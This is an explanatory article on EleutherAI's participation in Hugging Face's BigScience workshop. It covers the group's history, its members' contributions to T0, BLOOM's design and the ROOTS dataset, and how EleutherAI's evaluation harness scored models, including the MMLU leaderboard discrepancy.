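# EleutherAI's part in the BigScience workshop and its ties to Hugging Face

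## EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the BigScience workshop

EleutherAI is a non-profit institute that researches openly available language models, programs that learn to continue a text and underlie today's chatbots. It began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on a public server on the chat service Discord. Hugging Face is a company that runs the main public website for sharing AI models and datasets. From April 2021 to May 2022, it coordinated BigScience, an open research workshop that produced two language models: T0, an English model that follows plain-language instructions, and BLOOM, a much larger model that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Several people active in EleutherAI took part, but the group had no formal membership at the time, so separating its contributions from their individual work takes some care.

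### How EleutherAI began

In mid-2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called "weights"). OpenAI kept the weights to itself and let outsiders use GPT-3 only through its own interface. On a Discord server for AI enthusiasts, a few people began to ask, half joking, whether volunteers could build a copy. According to EleutherAI's retrospective on its first year (EleutherAI, 2021), one of them, Connor Leahy, already had access to many of Google's AI chips through a research programme, and nobody expected to get very far. They soon set up their own server, first called LibreAI and then EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. On its website, EleutherAI names Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as the founders.

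Few of EleutherAI's early members came from academic machine learning. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes them as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They wanted a model like GPT-3 that anyone could study, partly so that its dangers would not stay hidden inside a company. OpenAI had not released its training data either, so the volunteers assembled their own dataset, the Pile, and published it around New Year 2021. The cloud company CoreWeave then offered the processors for a larger model free of charge, asking instead for public thanks and the release of the weights.

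The models that followed were:

- GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, on 21 March 2021
- GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021
- GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, on 9 February 2022

The largest of them has about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters, so the original goal was not met. BigScience's BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, matched GPT-3 in size.

### What Hugging Face does

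Hugging Face's three founders set it up in New York to build a chatbot aimed mainly at teenagers, according to Digital Journal's *Hugging Face, the French start-up that became AI's warehouse* (2026). The company then turned to tools for other developers. These include the Hub, a website where people upload and download models and datasets, and the Transformers library, open-source code for loading, running and training those models. EleutherAI has long distributed its own models through both.

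Hugging Face was already well established when BigScience started. In a June 2021 talk, Tunstall (2021), who worked there, said that more than 5,000 companies used the Transformers library and that the Hub held over 1,000 datasets. The company has grown a lot since, and in late October 2026 its *Models* page listed almost 3.2 million models. The chipmaker Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive promised that developers would not need Nvidia hardware to use the platform (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*).

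### How BigScience started and grew

*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) traces the workshop to talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and two people responsible for Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with close to 2,700 graphics processors (GPUs): Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the public body that provides the machine, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the computing centre that runs it. The three discussed what such a machine could do for AI research and settled on training a language model with about 100 billion parameters.

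The organisers objected that companies had trained the existing models of that size in private. In its introduction to the project, BigScience pointed out that even researchers who could use GPT-3 had no access to its training data or its checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Without these, they could not answer many questions about its limits, biases or environmental impact. The organisers followed the example of CERN, the particle physics laboratory where thousands of scientists share one very expensive instrument.

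In February 2021 they applied for 5 million GPU hours on Jean Zay. They then opened the project to researchers outside France. Once it had more than 200 participants, BigScience became a one-year research workshop, which the organisers considered the most inclusive and flexible structure available. According to Tunstall, the grant was approved for the first half of the project on 19 April 2021. BigScience launched publicly on 28 April with an online event, held twice to suit different time zones. T0 came out in October 2021. The workshop closed on 27 May 2022 with a session at a computational linguistics conference, whose proceedings include EleutherAI's paper on GPT-NeoX-20B. BLOOM came out in July 2022.

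By then the ten working groups originally planned had become 30. Some worked on building the model, deciding where the text should come from, how to split it into units, which architecture to use and how to keep several hundred processors busy. Others studied evaluation, privacy, law, carbon emissions, or problems specific to biomedical and historical texts. Each group had chairs who coordinated its work, and the workshop's organisers encouraged participants to join more than one group.

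Figures for the workshop's size vary with who is counted. More than 1,200 people registered and received access to its communication channels, but Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the released models, data or software for only 365 of them. The 38 countries often cited alongside the 1,200 are where 308 of these contributors lived, although GENCI (2022) applied the figure to all participants. BigScience (2022) reported more than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries in the proceedings of the closing session, presumably counting everyone who had signed up.

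EleutherAI was an obvious place for such a project to find experienced people. The workshop's collective paper on its main model, *BLOOM* (2024), states that EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China that was developing large autoregressive language models before BigScience. Autoregressive models, including GPT-3, EleutherAI's models and BLOOM, write text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. The claim leaves out companies, Chinese institutions and other types of language model, which had a longer history of open release. It is also not an outside assessment, because EleutherAI's Stella Biderman was among the paper's many authors. It describes the field before the workshop and does not credit EleutherAI with a share of BLOOM.

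### Why EleutherAI's part is hard to delimit

Crediting EleutherAI with such a share requires knowing who belonged to it, and nobody kept a list in 2021 and 2022. Phang and colleagues write that EleutherAI had no formal notion of membership and that "membership is via self-identification". Many of the people involved also belonged to other institutions. Three of the paper's five authors listed a university alongside EleutherAI as their affiliation. When people with more than one affiliation wrote code for BLOOM, there was often no record of the capacity in which they did so.

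BigScience's working-group list includes Biderman, Gao, Jason Phang and Eric Hallahan, all active in EleutherAI, in several groups each. The list gives no affiliations. Participants put their own names forward, so a listing is evidence of interest but not necessarily of work, particularly as fewer than a third of the people who registered left a traceable contribution.

The remaining sources are the papers' author lists, the affiliations stated there, and EleutherAI's retrospectives. The author lists are the most reliable, but a paper may give only a person's employer or university. The retrospectives describe the links between people much better but are less reliable on dates. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI reports that "Stella and Jon" (presumably Biderman and Jonathan Tow) became heavily involved in BigScience in mid-2022. The workshop had formally ended by then, and the T0 paper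 had already listed Biderman and Gao as authors in October 2021. Either the date is wrong, at least for Biderman, or it refers only to the last stretch of work on BLOOM.

The same retrospective gives a stronger reason not to treat BigScience as an EleutherAI project. It covers the workshop under "Other Organizations", in a chapter on the group's "identity crisis" between April and July 2022. After GPT-NeoX-20B, several leaders left for new employers, and most of the members who remained active worked on projects that others had organised. EleutherAI itself led very little research in those months. On its website today, EleutherAI likewise says that members of its community "seeded or contributed to" BLOOM and several other projects. The group became a legal entity, a non-profit institute, only in early 2023.

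Biderman and Tow met Hailey Schoelkopf, Lintang Sutawika and Colin Raffel through BigScience, and all three later became prominent in EleutherAI's projects. Someone who looks them up now could easily credit EleutherAI with work the three did before they were involved with it.

### Two kinds of openness

Both groups called their research open, but they organised it differently. Anyone could join EleutherAI's Discord server and read everything on it except a few private channels for administration. Members discussed their research mostly in writing, so newcomers could search a project's history, see what had failed, and offer to help. They needed no degree or invitation.

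BigScience held most of its discussions on Hugging Face's company Slack, a workplace chat service, where participants had guest accounts limited to their own working groups' channels. BigScience described the workshop as open to people affiliated with a research organisation and to those with professional expertise in the project's social aspects. It told beginners that the workshop was not a good place to learn about AI. The organisers seem to have applied these criteria loosely, since Hallahan was an undergraduate in 2021. People outside the workshop could also see much of the work. Akiki and colleagues note that anyone could read the working documents by default, and that participants made many technical decisions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

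EleutherAI and BigScience also licensed their models differently. EleutherAI released GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits any use, including commercial use, as long as the user keeps the legal notices. BigScience wrote a new licence for BLOOM, the Responsible AI License (RAIL). It lets people download, use and adapt the model but forbids certain harmful uses, so BLOOM is not "open source" in the usual sense. The restrictions accompany an ethical charter that participants drafted together through meetings and written comments and adopted by questionnaire. The charter's values include inclusivity, openness and responsibility, and the working groups were supposed to apply them to their own decisions.

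Some EleutherAI members thought BigScience was not open enough. In 2022 Phang and colleagues claimed that EleutherAI was the only major research lab in the world to work mainly in public. They explained in an appendix that BigScience did not qualify because its Slack was open only to invited participants, but added that they did not mean to dismiss its work. The criticism is fair with regard to BigScience's conversations, but it does not account for the public documents. Outsiders could read what a BigScience group had written down, though they would have missed most of the discussion that led to it.

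Their other objection concerned alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Phang and colleagues granted that the RAIL licence took possible harms into account, but saw "little to no focus" in BigScience on technical alignment or on the risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. EleutherAI ran reading groups on these subjects and had called safety research a primary motivation for its work. BigScience's list of working groups is consistent with the criticism, as it included groups for bias and fairness, privacy, social impact and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but none for alignment. The organisers also warned newcomers that the workshop was not a community for general discussions of AGI, or AI with human-level abilities in all areas. Whether this was a failing depends on which dangers one considers most pressing.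 BigScience's founders worried mainly about harms that large models were already causing, above all to people who had no say in how companies built them.

Akiki and colleagues, writing in the same year, warmly mention EleutherAI as one of several collectives that counterbalance the rest of the field, but they do not answer these criticisms directly. They explain that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model on an existing collection of web text. The organisers wanted to avoid what they call a "train first, ask questions later" approach, so they sought out linguists, lawyers, librarians and social scientists, many of them outside their own networks and outside the richest countries. They saw openness largely as a matter of who took part in the decisions, while EleutherAI put more weight on who could watch and join.

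This breadth made the work harder to coordinate. Computing time was available only for a fixed period, so groups had to work in parallel on questions they would rather have settled one after another. In the survey at the end, respondents rated communication between groups well below communication within them, and some who had joined late had found it hard to get oriented. Only 24 people answered, so the survey is weak evidence.

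The organisers also considered founding a legal entity but decided against it, mainly because it would have taken too long. People in industry could join an informal project more easily, often without formal approval from their employers. But BigScience could not pay its contributors, and some companies' legal departments made it difficult for staff to take part at all. EleutherAI also depended on unpaid volunteers, and Phang and colleagues list members who drifted away or delivered late among its main problems. BigScience, however, had the backing of Hugging Face, which often put in its own resources when consensus came too slowly for a deadline. Two Hugging Face employees managed the programme, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the workshop would have achieved what it did without that help.

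## What EleutherAI members contributed to T0, BLOOM and its data

The most detailed record of individual work in BigScience is the contributor list in *BLOOM*. It sorts the paper's hundreds of authors into categories such as Dataset, Prompt Engineering, and Architecture and Objective, and many people appear in several. The list includes five of the seventeen people who wrote the September 2021 version of the evaluation harness, EleutherAI's software for running benchmarks on language models. The affiliations below are those they gave on BigScience's papers about T0 and about BLOOM's design.

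| Person | Stated affiliation | Categories in *BLOOM* |
|---|---|---|
| Stella Biderman | Booz Allen (a consulting firm) and EleutherAI | Major Contributors, Dataset, Prompt Engineering, Architecture and Objective, Evaluation and Interpretability, Broader Impacts, Applications |
| Niklas Muennighoff | Hugging Face | Major Contributors, Prompt Engineering, Architecture and Objective, Engineering, Evaluation and Interpretability, Broader Impacts |
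| Jonathan Tow | Not an author of either paper | Major Contributors |
| Leo Gao | EleutherAI | Prompt Engineering |
| Jason Phang | EleutherAI | Architecture and Objective |

"Major Contributors" is the strongest credit. It covers 35 people who were indispensable to BLOOM or spent more than 20% of their time on BigScience. Tow has this credit but is not listed under any particular task, so the list doesn't show what he did. He is not even in the evaluation category, though he is the second author of the harness. Eric Hallahan, who had signed up for several working groups, is not on the list.

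Muennighoff's work is the easiest to trace. He was the first author of the paper on BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that BigScience finetuned on prompts in 46 languages. He also devised the method that BigScience used to turn smaller BLOOM models into tools for searching and comparing texts. But he gave Hugging Face as his affiliation, so this work is at least as much the company's contribution as EleutherAI's. The paper's acknowledgements mention EleutherAI as an organisation only once, for donating computing power with CoreWeave for many of the evaluations.

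### T0 and its prompts

T0 came first, in October 2021. GPT-3 had shown that a large language model can attempt tasks zero-shot, that is, without solved examples. One popular explanation was that web text already contains many tasks implicitly, such as trivia questions with answers, so the model is trained on them as it learns to predict the next word. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) asked whether a much smaller model could gain the same ability if they trained it explicitly on many tasks.

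Contributors started from existing research datasets. A typical one contains pairs of sentences, each with a numerical label that records whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or neither. To turn these into text for a language model, a contributor wrote two templates. One put the sentences into a question, such as "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" The other turned the label into the answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". BigScience's PromptSource software could then fill in both templates for every example in the dataset.

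Thirty-six people from 24 institutions responded to the group's open call for prompts. They wrote 2,073 prompts for 177 English datasets, or about 12 per dataset. A prompt had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. The organisers otherwise encouraged variety, since nobody knew what made a prompt effective. In one prompt, the user claims to be an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora and asks whether two questions are similar enough to merge. Others reverse the original task, for example by asking for a document that fits a given summary.

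The group started with an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, already trained on about a trillion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word). They finetuned it on the prompted examples from 39 datasets. A single training run took about 27 hours on Google chips that the company had made available to Hugging Face.

The test depended on keeping some types of task out of the training entirely. The group held back every dataset for four of them:

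- judging whether one sentence follows from another
- working out what a pronoun refers to
- choosing the best way to complete a passage
- telling apart different senses of a word

They also trained T0 without any of the datasets that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of the 11 test datasets, although it is about 16 times smaller. The exceptions were HellaSwag and Winogrande, where the model has to complete a text sensibly. On HellaSwag, the instructions in the prompts seem to have been the problem. When the group removed them, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93%. The same change made little difference on Winogrande.

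The comparison probably favored GPT-3. OpenAI had reported GPT-3's score with one prompt per dataset, which Sanh and colleagues suspected was the best of several, while they reported T0's median score across all their prompts. They also ran GPT-3 on one dataset with the ten prompts they had used for T0. It scored 58.8% with OpenAI's own prompt, which was among the ten, instead of the published 63.5%. Its median score with the other nine was about 53%, close to guessing. T0 still scored well below models finetuned for the specific task.

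Biderman and Gao are among the T0 paper's authors. The group offered authorship to anyone who had contributed accepted prompts for at least three datasets, so by this rule each of them did so. Sanh and colleagues do not record which prompts the two wrote. The group says it sorted authors by their contributions of code, but the last author is Alexander Rush of Hugging Face, who helped develop the template language and tool, so Biderman's and Gao's places near the end of the list do not show how much they contributed. Victor Sanh, Albert Webson, Colin Raffel and Stephen Bach, who came mainly from Hugging Face and Brown University, led the project. Neither Biderman nor Gao is an author of the separate paper on PromptSource. EleutherAI counts T0 among the highlights of its members' research but describes the paper as led by BigScience, which seems right.

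### Choosing BLOOM's design

BigScience could train its main model only once, so it tried out design choices on smaller models first. The most basic choice was the architecture. T0, like T5, is an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another writes the output. GPT-3 is a causal decoder, which treats input and output as one continuous text and uses only what came before each point. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compared these two and a hybrid, the non-causal decoder, which can use the whole input at once.

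They trained every model on 168 billion tokens of web text. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, so each model needed roughly the same amount of computation. On the tasks in EleutherAI's evaluation harness, the causal decoder answered 44.2% correctly, the non-causal decoder 43.5% and the encoder-decoder 39.9%, against 32.9% for random guessing. On the tasks from the T0 paper, all three scored too close to chance for a meaningful comparison.

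Finetuning the models on T0's prompts reversed the order, and the best model was now an encoder-decoder trained to fill in gaps in text, as T5 had been. BigScience wanted a model that could write freely and also do well after finetuning. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues found that they could train a causal decoder first, then convert it to a non-causal decoder and continue training it on gap-filling. The converted model learned gap-filling 3.3 times faster than one that started from scratch. BigScience chose a causal decoder for BLOOM.

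No author of this study listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. Most worked at Hugging Face, Google or the French company LightOn. They thank Biderman for comments.

EleutherAI's members were more involved in the other design study. For *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained causal decoders with 1.3 billion parameters, usually on 112 billion tokens, and changed one element at a time. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 27 tasks in the harness, where guessing would give 33.3%.

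| Element | Option | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The Pile | 42.79% |
| | C4 (filtered web text) | 42.77% |
| | OSCAR (filtered web text) | 41.72% |
| Position encoding | ALiBi | 43.70% |
| | Learned | 41.71% |
| | Rotary | 41.46% |
| | None | 41.23% |

The comparison of training data tested EleutherAI's approach to building the Pile, which combines web text with curated sources such as academic papers and computer code. C4 and OSCAR come only from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Le Scao and colleagues conclude that the mixture gives better results than web text alone. Their figures support this for OSCAR but not for C4, because the Pile's lead over C4 was only 0.02 percentage points, far too small to be meaningful with one model trained on each dataset. Their results suggest careful filtering of web text may matter about as much as adding curated sources.

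They also trained the Pile model for longer, up to 300 billion tokens, and its score rose to 43.46%. This was slightly better than the 42.94% scored by EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, which is the same size and was trained on the same dataset. An OpenAI model that they believed to be equally large scored 45.30%. They thought OpenAI's unreleased training data was the most likely reason for the higher score but could not check.

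BLOOM had to cover many languages, so it could not simply use the Pile, which is an English dataset. Training on many languages also lowered performance in English. A model trained on 13 languages scored 38.55% on the English tasks, about three points less than one trained only on the English part of OSCAR.

The clearest result concerned position encoding, the way a model keeps track of word order. Many models attach a learned marker to each position in the text. ALiBi instead makes the model pay less attention to more distant words. It beat the alternatives by about two percentage points, and BigScience adopted it for BLOOM. Ofir Press, who had introduced ALiBi, co-wrote the study. A model without any position encoding also did surprisingly well, which confirmed a finding Biderman published in 2021.

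BigScience kept a step that rescales the numbers entering the network, knowing that it reduced accuracy from 43.46% to 42.24%. Trial runs with 104 billion parameters had been unstable, and the step helped. According to *BLOOM*, it may have been unnecessary, because the final run used a different number format that probably solved the instability by itself.

Biderman and Phang both listed EleutherAI as an affiliation on this study, and Muennighoff listed Hugging Face. The five joint first authors were from Hugging Face and LightOn. Le Scao and colleagues do not say who ran which experiment, and the corresponding category in *BLOOM* covers both the people who ran experiments and those who wrote the two design papers. Biderman and Phang clearly took part, but their individual contributions are unclear.

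EleutherAI members seem to have had little involvement in the training run. The engineers used Megatron-DeepSpeed, which combines code from Nvidia and Microsoft, although EleutherAI had its own training software, GPT-NeoX. Of the five people in the first table, only Muennighoff appears under Engineering. EleutherAI's influence on the design is easier to see in its earlier releases. The Pile and GPT-Neo served as points of comparison, and the harness supplied scores for both studies.

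### How BigScience built ROOTS

BigScience trained BLOOM on ROOTS, a collection of 498 datasets with 1.61 terabytes of text. Developers of language models had usually gathered as much web text as possible and filtered it automatically. The *BLOOM* paper argues that this makes it hard to know where a text came from, and that the filters can do harm. In one earlier dataset, a block list meant to remove pornography also removed text related to LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English.

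BigScience wanted people to choose the sources instead. The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and later added others related to Swahili, Hindi and Urdu. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they took responsibility for selecting its sources. This was meant to prevent the errors that arise when software sorts web pages by language and no speaker checks the result. On this point, *BLOOM* cites an audit of such datasets that Biderman co-wrote with many others.

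Participants then identified 252 sources, many of them at hackathons that BigScience held with groups such as Masakhane and LatinX in AI. They added websites they considered relevant to particular regions, as well as computer code from GitHub. This was still not enough text for a model of BLOOM's size, so BigScience took the remaining 38% of ROOTS from a newer version of OSCAR. Because OSCAR is ordinary web text, ROOTS differs less from earlier datasets than the stated principles suggest.

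Fluent speakers set the collection's filters for each language, aiming to keep text "written by humans for humans" and remove things like spam, without judging content or grammar. The team also deleted near-duplicates. In the OSCAR portion, where they saw the greatest privacy risk, they removed personal details such as social security numbers.

Jernite and colleagues (2022) proposed an international network to govern the data, in which designated hosts would look after it under agreements with its providers that specified what others could use it for. BigScience did not manage to set up the network before training began, but it did ask some providers for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing so that each remained traceable. It has released only the 223 components it can distribute given licences, privacy and agreements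 with the original custodians. Researchers who need the others can apply to join a project that analyses the full collection.

EleutherAI had already dealt with part of this problem in its own dataset, the Pile. *BLOOM* calls the Pile a step in the right direction because its creators favoured sources that others had already documented over newly crawled text. As evidence, it cites the Pile's datasheet, a structured description of the dataset's contents and origins that Biderman, Kieran Bicheno and Gao published in 2022. ROOTS also consists of many separately documented parts. But *BLOOM* does not say that BigScience copied this from EleutherAI, and it attributes the emphasis on human judgement and language expertise to the workshop's own ethical charter. The Pile is therefore better described as a precedent for ROOTS than as its template. Biderman also helped write the Pile paper, the datasheet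 and *BLOOM*, so the praise is not independent.

She is the only one of the five in *BLOOM*'s Dataset category. This covers everyone who helped find, organise or process the data, including everyone who co-wrote the papers by Jernite and colleagues on governance, McMillan-Major and colleagues on the catalogue of sources, and Laurençon and colleagues on ROOTS itself. The category does not show which of these tasks or papers she worked on, but *BLOOM*'s references list her as a co-author of BigBio, a collection of biomedical datasets from another working group.

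### Who moved, and when

BigScience was one of several places that drew people away from EleutherAI during its lull in 2022, although it was unpaid and people could join without leaving EleutherAI. Most of the others were employers. Connor Leahy and Sid Black founded Conjecture, an alignment research company, Gao went to OpenAI, and most of the people experienced in image generation joined Stability AI. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI describes a vicious circle in which people left for places with more activity, which reduced activity at EleutherAI further.

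The lull cannot explain why EleutherAI members joined BigScience. T0 came out while EleutherAI was still busy with GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training ended in late January 2022. The study of BLOOM's design, which Biderman and Phang co-wrote, first appeared at the workshop's closing session in May 2022. Most of the work on it must have been done earlier, because BLOOM came out in July after about three and a half months of training.

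The retrospective's date of mid-2022 for heavy involvement may be accurate for Tow, although it does not fit Biderman's earlier work. Tow is not an author of the T0 paper or of either design study. In mid-2022 BigScience still had to evaluate the finished model, a task that would have suited his experience with the harness.

Three people came to EleutherAI through BigScience: Hailey Schoelkopf, Lintang Sutawika and Colin Raffel. *BLOOM* credits Schoelkopf only under evaluation, and Sutawika under prompts, architecture and evaluation. Raffel, then at Hugging Face, was a major contributor who proposed the research behind T0, trained all of its models and chose its name.

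They arrived at a good time for EleutherAI. Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning to revive the group as a research institute, and one of the first projects was Pythia, a set of language models for studying how models change during training. EleutherAI credits Schoelkopf and Shivanshu Purohit with getting it finished, and released the models in December 2022. Raffel later joined the institute's board.

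## EleutherAI's evaluation software in BigScience and at Hugging Face

BigScience made more direct use of the evaluation harness than of anything else EleutherAI had built by 2021. The workshop relied on it to choose BLOOM's design and to evaluate the finished model. From 2023, Hugging Face also used it to run a popular public ranking of language models. The ranking drew attention to the fact that two programs can produce very different scores for the same model on the same test.

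### How the harness scores a multiple-choice question

Free-form answers are hard to mark automatically, because a model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Software that recognised all of them would have to be a good language model itself. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this difficulty the "Key Problem" of evaluation. Most benchmarks avoid it by offering a fixed set of answers.

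For such a question, the harness doesn't ask the model to write anything. It places each possible answer after the question and reads off how probable the model considers each token of that answer, given everything before it. Then it adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

log P(answer | question) = log p(token 1 | question) + log p(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

A log-probability is zero for text that is certain and becomes more negative as the text becomes less likely. The harness takes the answer with the highest total log-probability as the model's choice.

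This rule tends to favour short answers, since every additional token adds another negative number. The harness therefore also offers a second score, called acc_norm, for which it divides each total by the answer's length in bytes. (In plain English text, one byte is one character.) Suppose the question is what causes the tides, and the model produces these totals:

| Answer | Length | Log-probability | Per byte |
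|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the wind" | 8 bytes | −4 | −0.5 |
| B: "the pull of the Moon" | 20 bytes | −6 | −0.3 |

A has the better raw total because the model assigns it about seven times the probability of B. When the scores are calculated per byte, B, the correct answer, comes out ahead. On another question the correction could as easily turn a right answer into a wrong one, so it matters which score a researcher reports. Dividing by the number of tokens would also correct for length, but models split text into tokens differently, so the score would depend partly on the splitting.

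The method works well for models like GPT-3 and BLOOM, which have only learned to continue text and may not answer in the required format. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. When these are unavailable, or for tasks such as translation, the harness can instead have the model generate text and then check the result.

### BigScience's version of the harness

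BigScience used 29 of the harness's tasks to choose BLOOM's architecture, according to *BLOOM*. To evaluate the finished model, BigScience wanted to run the same task with many different prompts, which the harness did not yet support.

On 21 November 2021, the workshop made its own copy of EleutherAI's code and connected it to PromptSource, its collection of volunteer-written prompts. According to the documentation, BigScience's *lm-evaluation-harness + promptsource* (2021), the software ran every available prompt for a task unless the user picked particular ones. Users could leave out prompts that changed the original task, such as those that reversed it. The copy could test encoder-decoder models like T0 as well as decoders like BLOOM, and it tracked the carbon emissions of each evaluation by default. BigScience warned that the copy was not backwards compatible with EleutherAI's version.

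BigScience wrote the prompts before BLOOM's release and did not refine them by trying them out on models. Reviewers checked their quality only by judging whether each prompt was a reasonable way to ask for the task. *BLOOM* gives several reasons for this. The organisers wanted to know what a new user could expect from the model without spending hours searching for the best wording. Other researchers would also find it hard to reproduce a score that depended on trial and error. Finally, anyone who tunes a prompt needs examples with known answers to see which wording works best, so the test is no longer truly zero-shot.

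The drawback is that untuned prompts can make a model look worse than it would with prompts written by experienced users. BLOOM's scores varied so much between prompts that testing it with only one would have given a rather arbitrary result. When BigScience had it translate from English to French without examples, its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, ranged from 7.90 to 21.96 across four prompts. With one example translation in the prompt, the range was 27.83 to 36.39.

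EleutherAI later added this feature to the main harness, along with other changes from BigScience's copy. Biderman and colleagues write that most papers from the workshop used it to report scores across several prompts. They count the T0 paper among these, but it first appeared a month before BigScience created the copy, so they may mean an earlier version of the tools. BigScience last updated its copy in May 2023.

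### How BLOOM compared with EleutherAI's models

*BLOOM* combines scores that BigScience measured itself with scores from earlier publications. The most direct comparison with an EleutherAI model is on SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks. BigScience ran BLOOM, GPT-J-6B, T0 and Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT through its version of the harness, giving each model the same five randomly selected prompts per task.

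Only T0, which had been finetuned for this kind of test, had impressive results. BLOOM, GPT-J-6B and OPT did clearly better than chance on two tasks, BoolQ and CB. On most of the others, their average was close to chance. Some individual prompts did better, which BigScience attributed mainly to statistical variation. With one solved example, BLOOM beat OPT on four tasks and matched it on the rest, which suggests that training on 46 languages had not hurt its English much. But this is weak evidence, because both models were near chance on many of the tasks.

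The comparison on HumanEval covers more of EleutherAI's models. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and a model solves one if the code it writes passes a set of tests. The percentages below show how often at least one of 1, 10 or 100 attempts succeeded.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (176 billion parameters) | 15.52% | 32.20% | 55.45% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 15.4% | 25.6% | 41.2% |
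| BLOOM-7.1B | 7.73% | 17.38% | 29.47% |
| GPT-J-6B | 11.62% | 15.74% | 27.74% |
| OpenAI's Codex-12B | 28.81% | 46.81% | 72.31% |

With one attempt per problem, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B solve almost the same number of problems (the difference is about a fifth of one problem), although BLOOM has almost nine times as many parameters. BLOOM does considerably better than GPT-NeoX-20B when both get more attempts. BigScience concluded that its models perform about as well as similar-sized models trained on the Pile, which has a similar share of code to ROOTS (around 13%, against 11%). This slightly overstates the performance of the smaller BLOOM model, which is well behind GPT-J-6B with one attempt. Codex, which OpenAI had finetuned on code, did better than all of these models.

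BigScience took all the HumanEval scores for other organisations' models from earlier papers. It says in general that it ran its experiments with its version of the harness, but does not say which software produced BLOOM's HumanEval scores. The comparison may therefore mix different code-generation settings, which can affect the results considerably.

*BLOOM* reproduces a third set of results, from HELM, an evaluation suite developed outside the workshop at Stanford University. HELM's developers had tested the models with five solved examples per question. In these tests, the BLOOM model was more accurate than GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-J-6B and roughly level with the original GPT-3, but less accurate than OPT and several newer models.

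### The Open LLM Leaderboard and the MMLU dispute

In 2023, Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their scores on a few benchmarks. The company supplied spare time on its computing cluster and published the results on the Hub. The tests ran on EleutherAI's harness, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the leaderboard as "just a wrapper" around the harness.

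One of the benchmarks was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In mid-2023, users noticed that LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, scored much lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper. The discrepancy affected a closely watched comparison with Falcon, a newer model from the United Arab Emirates. Analytics India Magazine reported that the researcher Yao Fu ran the test separately and found that LLaMA did better than Falcon.

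Hugging Face looked into it and found three programs in use, each with its own way of marking the same questions:

- The original code from MMLU's creators, which Meta had adapted, compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.
- HELM has the model generate an answer and checks whether it is the right letter. A model that prefers some other word gets no credit.
- The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

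The prompts also differed slightly; the harness, for instance, left out the opening line that names the subject. Hugging Face then ran the same models through all three programs. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
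| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B scored higher than both LLaMA models with the harness, but lower than both with either of the other programs. Meta's published number and the leaderboard's number were therefore both correct, but for different scoring methods. Users also found a bug in how the harness handled text for LLaMA models in particular, so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap.

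Hugging Face's own figures don't really support its concern that comparing only the four letters might help weaker models too much by ruling out all other responses. The weaker models scored about the same with the original code as with HELM, which allows any response, and they did best when the harness scored full answers. Scoring full answers helped EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, but it helped Falcon-7B more.

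Volunteers working on the harness, including a contributor known as ollmer, changed its MMLU test to match the original code. Hugging Face then reran all the models. The company concluded that an MMLU score means little unless the code that produced it is known, and that this made shared tools like the harness and HELM more valuable. That seems right, although quirks in a shared tool affect everyone who uses it, as had just happened.

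EleutherAI's researchers studied the problem more systematically in *Lessons from the Trenches*. They gave several models the same MMLU questions without solved examples, and scored either the answer letters or the answer texts. Mistral-7B got 58.6% with letters and 48.3% with texts. GPT-NeoX-20B did better with texts, getting 27.6% compared with 24.5% with letters. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they compared the letter format with a simpler one that shows the model only the question and scores each answer text. GPT-NeoX-20B got 26.5% in the letter format and 72.4% in the simpler one.

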